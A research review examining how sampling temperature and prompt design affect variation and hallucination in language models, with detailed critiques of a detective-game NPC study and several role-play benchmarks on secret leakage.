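Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, found no significant gap between the three methods at any level of diversity. Combining them didn't help either. Top-k with k = 500 and a temperature of 0.8 performed about as well as plain top-k with k = 30. But when they forced the model to a fixed level of randomness, even where it had been more certain, the results were much worse. Raters in both studies judged how good or plausible a short passage seemed without checking its facts, so these curves are not evidence about hallucination.

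*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) reported that min-p, a later method, improved both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the data and disagreed. The original analysis had left out a third of the human scores, all for a method that used temperature alone. With those scores restored, min-p was better in only 1 of 12 comparisons after correction for multiple tests. In a second human study, min-p beat the other methods only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others, so someone free to choose the setting would gain nothing from using it.

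Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tuned each method before comparing them, and kept only settings where at least 80% of the output was valid. The best embedding distance was 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for nucleus sampling, which was no better than temperature alone. Allowing only valid tokens in the first two steps raised the distance to 0.40. The spread around each figure was 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. We would expect the larger gain from the validity filter based on Lena's example, since the filter distinguishes "whist" from "tennis".

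### Tests of temperature on recent models

Raising the temperature still increases variation. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that generally fewer questions had sampled answers that all meant the same thing at higher temperatures. Temperature's effect on errors is much less regular.

| Model and measure | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, false or unsupported claims | 60.0% | 59.6% |
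| GLM-4.7, false or unsupported claims | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, invented answers about long documents | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, detected errors per rewritten document | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, endless output on long documents | 14.1% | 2.1% |

The first two rows come from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 950 conversations on law, medicine, research and coding. Outside the coding tasks, models had to cite a source for their claims, and an automatic judge looked up the sources. The rates are high because the benchmark is designed to be difficult, but changing the temperature moved them by less than half a point. Fan and colleagues could not run this test on GPT models, whose temperature users cannot set, and they left Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0 because Google warns that lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning.

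Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a larger test on 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Software generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers were known. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but one of the higher temperatures produced the least fabrication in 53%.

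Roig concludes from the second figure that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. The comparison doesn't support that, because it compares T = 0 with the best of three higher settings. If temperature had no effect, one of the higher settings would win about 75% of the time by chance, so 53% suggests that T = 0 had a slight advantage. The differences between temperatures were also small. At the shortest document length, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

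Low temperature did clearer harm on long documents, where some models began to repeat themselves and never stopped. Raising the temperature from T = 0 to T = 1 reduced these failures in Llama 3.1 8B from 14.1% of answers to 2.1%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it cannot leave a loop once that token always continues the repetition. This is a modern case of the likelihood trap.

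In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano's errors appeared to fall as temperature rose, but the standard deviation was larger than the average at every setting, so the trend may be noise.

Lena's example suggests why the overall effect is so small. Suppose the model has learned something wrong, so that the false word has a probability of 0.60 and the three valid words share the rest. The error rate is then 100% at T = 0 and 60% at T = 1, so a higher temperature helps. In the original example, the same change raises the error rate from 0% to 5%. If the false word were the most likely one in one question out of nine, and the other eight were like the original example, the two effects would cancel and the average error rate would be 11.1% at both temperatures.

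Neither Fan and colleagues nor Roig divided their questions in this way, but other work shows that models do favor some false answers. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models hallucinated with high certainty even at T = 1, and more often at T = 0.5. Part of this increase occurs simply because lower temperatures make any answer look more certain. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), the same three physics questions stayed hard for Gemini 3 models when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) notes that lowering the temperature makes output more repeatable but cannot correct what a model has learned wrongly.

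These results do not extend to very high temperatures. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study that used a language model to simulate shoppers, answers became erratic and nonsensical at temperatures above 1.8.

### Are creativity and factuality "fundamentally at odds"?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, say that they are. They argue that sampling less likely words makes text more original and also makes it less accurate, and they express the conflict as an equation:

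A + αC = κ

A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is the weight given to creativity, and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ is fixed, any gain in C requires a loss in A. But the paper assumes this equation without deriving it, so the trade-off is also an assumption.

The equation fails in Lena's case if A is the share of valid answers and C is the chance that two samples differ. Making the valid words equally likely raises C from 0.57 to 0.70 and leaves A at 0.95, but the result could be considered a different model with a larger capacity. The truncation example leaves the model unchanged. Removing "tennis" and then applying T = 2 raises A from 0.95 to 1 and C from 0.57 to 0.62. That depends on the false word ranking last, but one such case is enough to show that the sum is not fixed.

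To write anything new, a model has to give some probability to text it has not seen, but that text need not be false. A sentence about Lena losing at whist on Mill Road may appear nowhere in the training data and still agree with everything in the case file. Mohsin and colleagues also discuss the view that improvisation requires hallucination, but the need to produce unseen text does not establish it. Nor do their separate proofs that every model must sometimes hallucinate, because those proofs don't show that more variation means more hallucination.

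The paper accepts an exception for questions with many valid answers, as in creative writing, where sampling more widely can add variety without making the output less correct. Sampling more widely is dangerous when the model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge. According to Mohsin and colleagues, models have no explicit way to tell these situations apart, so the same fixed temperature applies to both. Lena, for example, could name any card game but only one street. If the model's first choice of street was right, a temperature high enough to vary the game also makes a wrong street more likely.

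This narrower claim is sound, but it applies to using one temperature for every word. Even then, the tests at temperatures between 0 and 1 suggest that the average increase in factual errors is often too small to notice. Prompts differ because they can change the probabilities of particular words. Adding the case file to Lena's prompt could make "tennis" less likely without affecting "whist", though a stricter prompt might suppress both.

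## What did the detective-game experiment find about tight prompts and roles?

Figueiredo and Elumeze offer only weak evidence that tight prompts steadied the quest-giving character but hampered the suspects' improvisation. Ten people played a tightly prompted and a loosely prompted version of the game and rated them about the same. An LLM judge then compared the tight prompt with an even more structured one. The more structured prompt had lower average scores for variation, relevance and hallucination. Its relevance and hallucination scores were steadier, but the published figures suggest that the quest-giver's variation and relevance scores fell too.

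### The game and its three prompt designs

In *The Interview*, the player talks aloud to three characters, all voiced by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Interviewer opens the case, works as the player's detective partner and listens to theories about the crime. Figueiredo and Elumeze call this character the quest-giver because it tells the player what to do. The other two characters, Sarah and Mark, are suspects. Sarah committed the murder, and Mark, her lover, falsely confesses to it.

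After a pilot with five people, Figueiredo and Elumeze moved the interrogations earlier in the game and replaced typed questions with speech. In the pilot, players had few chances to talk to the characters until near the end.

They wrote three designs for the characters' prompts but never tested all three together.

| Design | What shapes the character | Rated by players | Scored by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
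| Low-constraint | A general description of role and personality | Yes | No |
| High-constraint | Detailed traits, rules of behavior and limits set by the story | Yes | Yes |
| JSON+RAG | Traits and rules selected for each turn, plus retrieved passages | No | Yes |

The high-constraint prompt includes each character's JSON file of rules, such as which player phrases change a suspect's emotional state. The low-constraint version leaves this file out, so GPT-4o has more freedom to decide how a suspect reacts.

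In the JSON+RAG design, software prepares a new prompt for every turn. It rewrites the player's question as a search query and looks for relevant passages in the game's background material and the conversation so far. Meanwhile, a second program checks the character's current state and selects the traits and rules that apply. The software then combines the passages, traits and rules in a template and sends the result to GPT-4o. The JSON is part of the input, and the characters still reply in ordinary speech, whereas the models in Parikh's experiment had to answer in JSON.

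The high-constraint prompt is therefore the tighter design in the player study and the looser one in the judge study. In their discussion, Figueiredo and Elumeze contrast JSON+RAG with "free-text prompts", although the high-constraint design already used JSON rules. They describe JSON+RAG as constraining the output further, but it also changes which background passages the model receives. Because it selects only the relevant rules, it may give the model fewer rules on a given turn. The experiment cannot show whether a difference between these two designs comes from the retrieval, the selection of rules or the tighter structure.

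### What the players reported

The ten players were recruited through classroom announcements and a university mailing list. Each played both versions for about 30 minutes, with a five-minute break between them. Half started with the high-constraint version, and nobody knew how the versions differed. After each session, the players rated 28 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered the characters' believability (eight), engagement (eight), consistent behavior (six) and technical problems such as delays (six).

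None of the 28 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (all p above .30). The average over all the items was 4.28 for the high-constraint version and 4.07 for the low-constraint one (p = .36). These were the largest differences:

| Statement, shortened | High-constraint | Low-constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed repetitive or unnatural content | 3.43 | 2.57 |
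| Lost track of time | 4.10 | 3.67 |
| Could recover easily from a mistake | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| Found error messages and instructions clear | 3.70 | 3.33 |
| Felt the game adapted well to their inputs | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Felt things happened automatically | 3.56 | 3.88 |

The first result is what we would expect if tight prompts reduce variation, but it probably comes from only seven players. The ratings are whole numbers, so with ten players or fewer, only seven answers can produce both averages, 3.43 (24/7) and 2.57 (18/7). The total ratings therefore differ by six points across seven people. The statement players rated also combines repetition with unnaturalness and doesn't specify which character was repetitive.

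With only ten players, the study had little chance of finding a difference on any single item. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives when researchers run many tests, requires the smallest of 28 p-values to be below .05/28, or about .0018. One of the two tests that Figueiredo and Elumeze used was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each player's two ratings. Even if all ten players' ratings differed in the same direction, its exact p-value would be 2/2¹⁰, or about .00195, so this test could not have produced a significant result on any item.

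Their other test, the paired t-test, could have done so only if the average gap had been at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the players' individual gaps. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The phrase "all p above .30" also makes the result sound more conclusive than it is. If these are corrected p-values, the smallest uncorrected one could have been as low as .30/28, or about .011.

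Figueiredo and Elumeze acknowledge that the study could miss small effects and doesn't prove the two versions equivalent. They read it as evidence against large differences. That reading is too strong for individual items, because a conventionally large difference could easily have missed significance in the corrected tests.

The players' comments suggest a clearer contrast. They described the high-constraint version as "steady" and "accurate" but sometimes "on-rails", and the low-constraint version as "livelier" and "more engaging" but sometimes confusing. These descriptions fit the repetition ratings better than the ratings for losing track of time, a sign of engagement, which were higher in the high-constraint version.

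The idea of different roles may also have come from the comments. Players found the Interviewer's consistency reassuring, and they liked the suspects' improvisation even though it was risky. But this preference doesn't show that the loose prompt made the suspects better. One player who praised the suspects' replies was talking about the high-constraint version.

Technical problems probably hid some of the prompts' effects. Players struggled to tell when to speak, the software sometimes misheard them, and replies could take about three seconds. Figueiredo and Elumeze found that giving the model more context made the characters more coherent but slower. They argue that players notice delays and confusing controls before they notice a carefully written prompt. That is plausible for a first session, but the study didn't vary the delays or controls, so it cannot show that they caused the small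 differences.

### What the LLM judge scored

In the second study, which involved no players, Figueiredo and Elumeze wrote 60 scripted interactions, 20 for each character. They ran each one twice with the high-constraint prompt and twice with JSON+RAG, producing 240 answers. GPT-4o, with its temperature set to 0, then scored the answers for variation, relevance and hallucination, each from 1 to 4. The hallucination scale was reversed, so a higher score means fewer contradictions.

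The number in parentheses is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average.

| Score | High-constraint | JSON+RAG | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 3.08 (0.28) | 2.83 (0.38) | −0.24 |
| Relevance | 3.28 (0.67) | 2.93 (0.25) | −0.22 |
| Hallucination, reversed | 3.33 (0.75) | 3.17 (0.42) | −0.04 |

Cliff's delta compares every JSON+RAG score with every high-constraint score. It is the share of comparisons in which JSON+RAG does better minus the share in which it does worse, so a negative value favors the high-constraint prompt. The differences in variation and relevance were statistically significant (p < .01). Figueiredo and Elumeze call both effects small and treat the difference in hallucination as negligible.

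The variation result comes from a small number of changed scores. The judge compares two answers to score variation, so each of the 60 interactions should have one whole-number score per design. Only one set of whole-number scores fits the published averages and standard deviations:

- High-constraint: 55 scores of 3 and five of 4.
- JSON+RAG: 50 scores of 3 and ten of 2.

These scores also give a Cliff's delta of −0.24, which matches the published value. If this reconstruction is right, the judge gave 105 of the 120 pairs of answers the same score, 3, and the other 15 pairs account for the entire effect.

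Two answers are also very few for measuring variation. By chance, a character with ten possible alibis could give the same one twice and look less varied than a character with only two who gives both. Averaging over 60 prompts reduces this noise, but each character still has only 20 pairs of answers per design. Karouzos and colleagues, by comparison, sampled 16 answers to every prompt.

### Did JSON+RAG trade variation for stability?

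Figueiredo and Elumeze interpret these results as a trade-off in which more stability on one dimension often means less improvisation on another. The averages don't show this trade-off. JSON+RAG is off the Pareto frontier because it scored lower on all three dimensions than the high-constraint prompt, which is on the frontier. A designer who went by the averages would therefore have no reason to choose JSON+RAG.

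JSON+RAG had smaller standard deviations for relevance (0.25 against 0.67) and hallucination (0.42 against 0.75), which is evidence that it was more stable on those two scores. Its standard deviation for variation was larger (0.38 against 0.28).

The smaller spread in relevance scores is not clearly an improvement. The JSON+RAG scores were nearly all close to 3. The high-constraint scores must have included some well above 3 and some below it, because scores between 3 and 4 alone could not produce both their average and spread. JSON+RAG may have removed some of the worst answers, but it also removed many of the best, and the average fell.

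The case for stability is stronger for hallucination. One serious contradiction from the Interviewer could send the player after the wrong person, so a designer might accept a slightly lower average score to get fewer very bad answers. The smaller spread is consistent with fewer such answers, but a count of each character's lowest scores would show this directly, and Figueiredo and Elumeze don't give one in the main text.

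The standard deviations also measure how much scores differed from one question or character to another, rather than how consistently the same question was answered. A player would notice if they asked the Interviewer the same question twice and got a useful answer only once. The published spread would not show this difference, because Figueiredo and Elumeze averaged the scores of the two answers before combining the 60 interactions.

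### Which characters changed?

The main claim depends on differences between the characters, but the published figures for them are incomplete. Figueiredo and Elumeze name both Mark and Sarah when they say that JSON+RAG reduced the suspects' variation from 3.20 to 2.75 and their relevance from 3.50 to 2.85 (p < .05, medium effects). Two sentences later, they write that the suspects showed "only negligible differences". In their summary table, Mark became less varied and less believable while the effect on Sarah was neutral, so the second statement may have been meant for Sarah alone.

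The main text gives no averages for the Interviewer, but the overall averages and the figures for the suspects limit what the Interviewer's averages could have been. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published numbers.

| Characters | Variation, high-constraint | Variation, JSON+RAG | Relevance, high-constraint | Relevance, JSON+RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.08 | 2.83 | 3.28 | 2.93 |
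| Published suspect figures | 3.20 | 2.75 | 3.50 | 2.85 |
| Interviewer and Sarah, if those figures are Mark's | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Interviewer alone, if those figures cover both suspects | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Reading the published figures as covering both suspects doesn't fit the reconstructed scores. For both suspects to average 3.20 on variation, at least eight of their 40 high-constraint scores would have to be 4s, and there were only five 4s among all three characters. If the figures did cover both suspects, they would show that JSON+RAG made the Interviewer more relevant and more varied. That would strongly support matching prompts to roles, although it would contradict the paper's description of the Interviewer as "less flexible".

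The figures are more likely to be Mark's. If so, he accounts for about 60% of the total loss in both variation and relevance. The summary table suggests that Sarah's scores hardly changed, so the Interviewer would account for almost all the rest, losing about 0.3 points on variation and 0.4 on relevance, compared with 0.45 and 0.65 for Mark.

On this reading, the more structured prompt lowered both the quest-giver's and the suspect's scores, the suspect's by more. This is a weaker result than if the prompt had helped one role and harmed the other. The Interviewer may still have become steadier, as Figueiredo and Elumeze say, but readers cannot check this because the main text gives no standard deviations for individual characters.

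Even a larger loss for Mark could be due to chance. Showing that the effect depends on the role requires testing whether the change for Mark differs from the change for Sarah. A significant change for Mark and a nonsignificant one for Sarah would not be enough, because the two changes could still be close in size. In the main text, Figueiredo and Elumeze report no test comparing the two changes.

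The study also has only one quest-giver. The characters differ in personality, background material and JSON files as well as in role, so Mark's file may have been a poor fit for his questions. Figueiredo and Elumeze acknowledge part of this problem in their limitations, noting that retrieval or the fit of the JSON rules could affect each role differently. Testing several quest-givers and several suspects would help separate the effect of the role from the quality of a particular file.

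Sarah's results also fit poorly with the explanation based on roles. Figueiredo and Elumeze argue that suspects need freedom because their alibis depend on improvisation. Yet they classify Sarah as a supporting character with "filler dialogue", although she is the killer and has the most to hide. If tight prompts were harmful because a character had a secret to hide, we would expect them to harm Sarah's dialogue at least as much as Mark's. The paper's summary table instead reports a neutral effect for Sarah, with minor gains in clarity.

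### The judge and the missing loose prompt

GPT-4o wrote and scored the answers, so contradictions it failed to detect while playing Mark may also go undetected in the scoring. Scores from human raters or a different model would help check for this. A bias toward its own writing wouldn't automatically favor either design, because it wrote both sets of answers.

Figueiredo and Elumeze warn that a judge might prefer regular, structured text and undervalue creative departures from it. If JSON+RAG's answers were more regular, this bias would have raised their scores. JSON+RAG still scored lower, so the true gap could be larger than the published one. A halo effect could instead have exaggerated the gap by lowering all three JSON+RAG scores together. The study has no human ratings to show which bias mattered more, and Figueiredo and Elumeze describe the judge's scores as design probes rather than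 ground truth.

The authors also caution that their players were students who played each version for about half an hour. New players may welcome repetition while they learn the game and want more variety later. The authors describe the group as infrequent to moderate players and say that four of the ten played games at least once a month, but their table of participants lists seven who did.

The biggest gap in the design, which these limitations don't cover, is that the judge never scored the low-constraint prompt. The study therefore cannot show how the suspects' improvisation changes between a loose prompt and a tight one. It shows only what happened when a more elaborate system replaced a detailed prompt. Also, no one played the JSON+RAG version, so the claim that its suspects were less believable is based on a model's assessment of scripted exchanges.

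Figueiredo and Elumeze argue that the limitations don't undermine their main contribution, including the finding that the value of a prompt design depends on the role. That finding could still be true despite the small sample and short sessions. The missing comparisons are a more serious problem, because the experiment would have produced much the same results if JSON+RAG had been slightly worse for every character.

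### Settings between 0 and 1

Figueiredo and Elumeze propose giving each role its own adjustable settings, an approach they call Symbolically Scaffolded Play. The Interviewer would have strict rules against introducing new facts or revealing the solution. A setting called guidance intensity, from 0 to 1, would rise when the player had trouble finding evidence or the suspects were evasive. The Interviewer would also recap the case more often as contradictions accumulated.

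A suspect would have a list of forbidden facts and a map of the events in the alibi. Within those limits, an evasiveness setting between 0 and 1 would fall when the player built rapport and rise when the player damaged it. A separate probability of disclosing information would rise when the player presented consistent evidence.

Lena's evasiveness might start at 0.8 and fall to 0.6 after the player speaks kindly to her. If the player then mentions a neighbor who saw her leave her sister's apartment early, the probability of disclosure might rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The game would save these values in a shared JSON file that all the characters would consult on later turns. The Interviewer could then offer more help because Lena was still being evasive.

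Neither study tested this proposal. The JSON rules in the existing game used words such as "low" and "high", and Figueiredo and Elumeze introduced the numerical ranges when discussing their results. An experiment would have to show that GPT-4o consistently behaves differently at an evasiveness of 0.6 than at 0.8. A number written in a prompt is text that the model has to interpret, whereas temperature changes the model's probabilities through a fixed formula.

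For the disclosure setting, the software could draw a random number to allow disclosures with a probability of exactly 40%, but only telling the model that the probability was 0.4 would not guarantee that rate. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a model repeatedly named the same city when asked for a random one, so a model might not follow a stated probability closely.

The proposal grew out of Figueiredo's research on tutoring and borrows from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A classical fuzzy system uses formulas called membership functions to rate a student as, for example, 0.7 "confused" and 0.3 "confident". It applies its rules in proportion to those values and then converts the results into a single action, a step called defuzzification. Figueiredo (2025) acknowledges in *Fuzzy, Symbolic, and Contextual* that the tutoring system has no formal membership functions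 or defuzzification. The language model instead chooses its response based on descriptions of different levels of understanding.

The first version of the method, described in Figueiredo's (2025) *A Fuzzy Logic Prompting Framework for Large Language Models*, combined a plain-language description of the tutor's role with a JSON file of teaching rules. GPT-4 wrote 200 simulated tutoring scenarios and graded the responses of four models. The combined prompt scored higher than a short, generic prompt on teaching support and on adapting to the student. In a further comparison of three versions, the JSON file alone scored best on teaching support, ahead of the combined prompt. This result is uncertain because the overall test was not significant (p = .08), but it is not evidence that more instructions always help.

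In the later study, Figueiredo added a memory of the conversation and tested five prompts on ten simulated dialogues each. The full system had the highest average score on all five scales, including how well the tutor responded to the student and the earlier conversation. Removing the memory, the teaching rules or the role description lowered the scores for the related skills. GPT-4 again did all the grading, and no real students took part.

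Figueiredo and Elumeze say that the game confirms the principle behind this work, but adding structure made tutoring responses fit their context better, while the more structured game design lowered relevance. This may be because the tutoring studies compared a structured prompt with a basic one, whereas the high-constraint game prompt already contained detailed rules. Structure might help up to a point, then stop helping or start to do harm. Neither tutoring study measured variation, so they don't show whether the better responses were also more alike.

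### Replications and follow-ups

No direct replication of the experiment appears to have been published by December 2026. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026), a review that selected 42 papers from three research databases, doesn't cite the experiment. The review covers papers up to early 2026 but leaves out preprints that those databases don't index, so the omission is weak evidence about the experiment's quality.

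Mian and colleagues' review of 42 papers on game characters found that user studies typically had about 25 to 30 participants, often students at a single location. The detective-game experiment's ten participants were few even in a field of small studies. Of the papers reviewed, 33 used JSON or another structured output, and 23 described the tension between controlling characters and letting them behave unpredictably as an open problem. Figueiredo and Elumeze were therefore asking a common question, though their experiment doesn't settle it.

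Answers are hard to compare across studies because researchers have no shared test of whether a character is believable. Mian and colleagues also judged that fewer than 30% of the papers gave enough information for others to repeat the work. Publishing the detective game's scores for each character and interaction would resolve much of the uncertainty about the Interviewer without a repeat of the experiment.

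In the closest later experiment, a detective game by Rahmati and Zhao, 33 people questioned a suspect controlled either by one model with a long prompt or by a more structured system. After correction, none of the nine survey items differed significantly between the two versions, similar to the result of the earlier player study. But the game has no quest-giver, so it cannot test whether structure helps quest-givers and harms suspects.

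## Do other studies of played characters show the same trade-off?

Other studies of role-playing models find trade-offs, but not the one Figueiredo and Elumeze describe. Some models hallucinate more when they play characters better, while others play characters better and hallucinate less. Instructions that stop a character from leaking secrets can also stop it from saying things it is allowed to say. None of these studies compares the effect of loose and tight prompts on different roles, so none tests the claim that tight prompts make quest-givers steadier but hamper suspects.

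### Better acting and more hallucination

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, FURINA, around 20 characters, half Chinese and half English. Ten are established characters that appear in models' training data, and ten are new. The characters talk in groups with 1,471 others, and the tested model writes the next line for one of the 20 at 7,181 points in these conversations. Each line counts toward only one of five scores: use of context, recall of facts, reasoning about one's own actions, handling of the conversation, and natural phrasing.

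GPT-4.1 writes a reference line and also judges whether that line or the tested model's is better, comparing them once in each order. A clear win earns the tested model 3 points, a slight win 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss nothing. Performance is the total as a percentage of the maximum, so it measures how often and how clearly a model beats GPT-4.1. It doesn't measure variation, which would require several versions of the same line. The closest measure is the score for natural phrasing, which penalizes repetition of earlier dialogue.

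The scoring also rewards risk. A model that was always slightly better than GPT-4.1 would score 33%, but one that won clearly half of the time and lost badly the other half would score 50%. If bold lines bring both clear wins and more errors, the scale will favor models that write such lines. However, a line that hallucinates automatically loses on context and facts, which works against this advantage.

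A second model counts hallucinations by checking whether GPT-4.1's explanations of its verdicts mention one, without checking the line itself. A line counts only if the explanations for both orders mention the problem, so the rates exclude any error that GPT-4.1 overlooked. The rates may also be too low for GPT-4o and o3, which come from the same developer as GPT-4.1.

The table shows the Chinese results. The first four rows compare one model with its reasoning mode ("thinking") turned off and on. The last two rows compare different models from the same developer.

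| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Performance | Hallucination on context | Hallucination on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46 → 52 | 6.67% → 8.24% | 5.31% → 9.95% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63 → 69 | 5.10% → 6.97% | 3.32% → 9.02% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60 → 69 | 6.18% → 8.05% | 5.84% → 6.23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 → 46 | 3.83% → 2.06% | 4.51% → 2.39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 37 → 73 | 7.65% → 3.43% | 8.75% → 3.05% |
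| GPT-4o → o3 | 25 → 50 | 1.37% → 2.94% | 0.93% → 2.39% |

Performance rose in every row, while hallucination rose in four and fell in two. The Qwen3 rows are the best evidence for a trade-off because only the reasoning setting changed. Both hallucination rates rose at all three sizes, in English as well as Chinese. The largest model's hallucination rate on context in English rose from 4.04% to 11.47%. But Claude improved on all three measures in Chinese, so reasoning doesn't always increase hallucination.

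Wu and colleagues go further and describe a Pareto frontier between performance and reliability across all the models. In the table, only GPT-4o, Claude with reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are on that frontier, because DeepSeek-R1 beats the other eight versions on performance and both hallucination rates. Among the four, better performance comes with more hallucination, but this is true of any such frontier, because a model that did worse than another on both would not be on it. The pattern therefore doesn't show that improving one score makes the other worse.

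In English, the frontier almost disappears. o3 had the highest performance, 44, and the lowest hallucination rate on facts, 1.86%. Its rate on context was 0.81%, the second lowest after GPT-4o's 0.48%. The published English rates on context all fit whole-number counts out of 619 lines, which would mean five hallucinations for o3 and three for GPT-4o. This gap looks large in Wu and colleagues' reliability score, which divides 100 by the hallucination rate and so gives about 123 for o3 and 208 for GPT-4o. They acknowledge that o3 breaks through the frontier to some extent.

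### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

A character may say something it couldn't know because the model failed to recognize the limits of the character's knowledge, or because the model recognized them and answered anyway. A hallucination rate combines the two cases, but *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) separated them by having six models play 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions.

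An awareness question asks whether the character knows about something from a later century or another story's world, and the correct answer is always no. In a separate conversation, a compliance question asks for a fact about the same thing. It offers four answers and an option to decline, and declining is always correct.

| Model | Answered instead of declining | Recognized the limit but answered | Recognized the limit | Neither recognized it nor declined |
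|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 72.1% | 91.3% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 52.0% | 94.1% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.9% | 37.4% | 87.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.8% | 50.3% | 86.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 24.7% | 62.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.6% | 33.6% | 94.0% | 2.0% |

For every model, answering despite recognizing the limit was more common than failing on both questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, recognizing the limit and answering seem unrelated. It recognized the limit in 94.0% of cases and answered in 35.6%. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in 33.5% of cases, and the actual figure was 33.6%.

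Han and colleagues also checked whether the models had the facts or had guessed the right option. They asked about the same facts again while the model played the character the question was about, who would know the answer. This confirmed 78% to 100% of the cases in five of the six models, but only 50.5% in Qwen3-8B, so more of that model's correct answers may have been guesses.

The test probably overstates awareness, because a model that tended to say no would pass the awareness questions without understanding the character. It may also overstate failures to comply, because these characters had only one way to decline, while a character in a game could express confusion or ask what the player meant. Han and colleagues regard their compliance figures as a lower bound because the models answered the two kinds of question in separate conversations.

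In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) let the characters speak freely and put the secret in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who doesn't understand Spanish what they said. The model has to understand the sentence but answer as a character who doesn't.

Each of the 480 scenes has a twin with a different object and place. Zhang takes the percentage of replies that name the scene's own secret and subtracts the percentage that name the twin's. This leak score is about 0 if the characters only guess and 100 if they always reveal the secret. Across 11 open-weight models, it averaged 66.7 for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 for speech the character couldn't hear.

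When Zhang asked the models out of character whether the character could hear and understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly at least 87% of the time. In the scenes where they answered correctly, the leak score was still 68.4. One character said it couldn't understand the speech, then revealed what it was about: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

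A second set of scenes had simpler prompts and invented characters. The average leak scores were 74.7 for unheard speech, 35.6 for foreign speech, 60.6 for hidden actions and 72.0 for private messages. The secrets also affected what characters did. In a test of four models, moving the secret to another place changed where the characters chose to search.

Proprietary models did much better. Five of the six had leak scores of 9.0 or lower in the main tests, and they still passed on permitted information about 99% of the time. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26.0 when the prompt only listed the languages the character knew, but more reasoning reduced this to 3.0. Reasoning made little difference to most of the open-weight models. These results and FURINA's suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the kind of error.

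### The same secret in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B had a leak score of 51 for unheard speech in Zhang's first study and at most 4 in part of the second. To find out why, Zhang replaced the features of the second study's prompts with those of the first, but didn't change the rules about what the character could hear.

| What changed | Model | Leak score before | Leak score after |
|---|---|---|---|
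| Layout of the scene data | Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 |
| Character description | Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 68 |
| Both of these, the general instructions and the question | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 67 |
| The same four features | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 21 |
| The same four features | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| The same four features | Four other proprietary models | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The first two effects were even larger in 96 new scenes, where Gemma's leak score rose from 0 to 96 and Qwen's from 6 to 72. The open-weight models could still report speech the character had heard, so the new format hadn't simply made them misread the scenes.

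Two prompts that differ in strictness usually differ in layout and wording too, and those differences alone can move a model from almost no leaks to leaks in most replies. Any study that compares one loose prompt with one tight prompt has this problem, including the detective-game experiment. A fair test would use several layouts at each level of strictness.

Zhang added a rule telling the models that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand. This lowered the leak scores by about 20 points, but characters also became 9 percentage points less likely to pass on information they were allowed to share. Use of permitted information fell more when six models had to filter the scene themselves before answering, by 28.6 points for foreign speech and 41.2 for private messages. Qwen3.8-27B's filter reduced one sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese", even for a character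 who understood Japanese.

In both cases, the characters leaked less but became less relevant. The trade-off largely disappeared when software did the filtering, replacing each hidden event with whatever the character could observe, such as someone putting an object away. Across the 11 open-weight models, the average leak score fell from 60.7 to 0, and the use of permitted information rose by 0.6 points. This method requires the game to keep an accurate record of what each character can perceive. Zhang's scenes were short, with one secret each, so a long investigation might be harder to filter.

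### Stories under pressure from players

Keeping one secret in a short scene is easier than keeping a whole story consistent. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 film synopses into interactive stories. One model narrates each story while another plays a difficult player, who might try to skip ahead or accuse someone without evidence. After each turn, software using a language model checks whether the narrator has contradicted an established fact, broken a rule of the plot or ignored what the player did. The story ends at the first confirmed fault, or after 100 turns.

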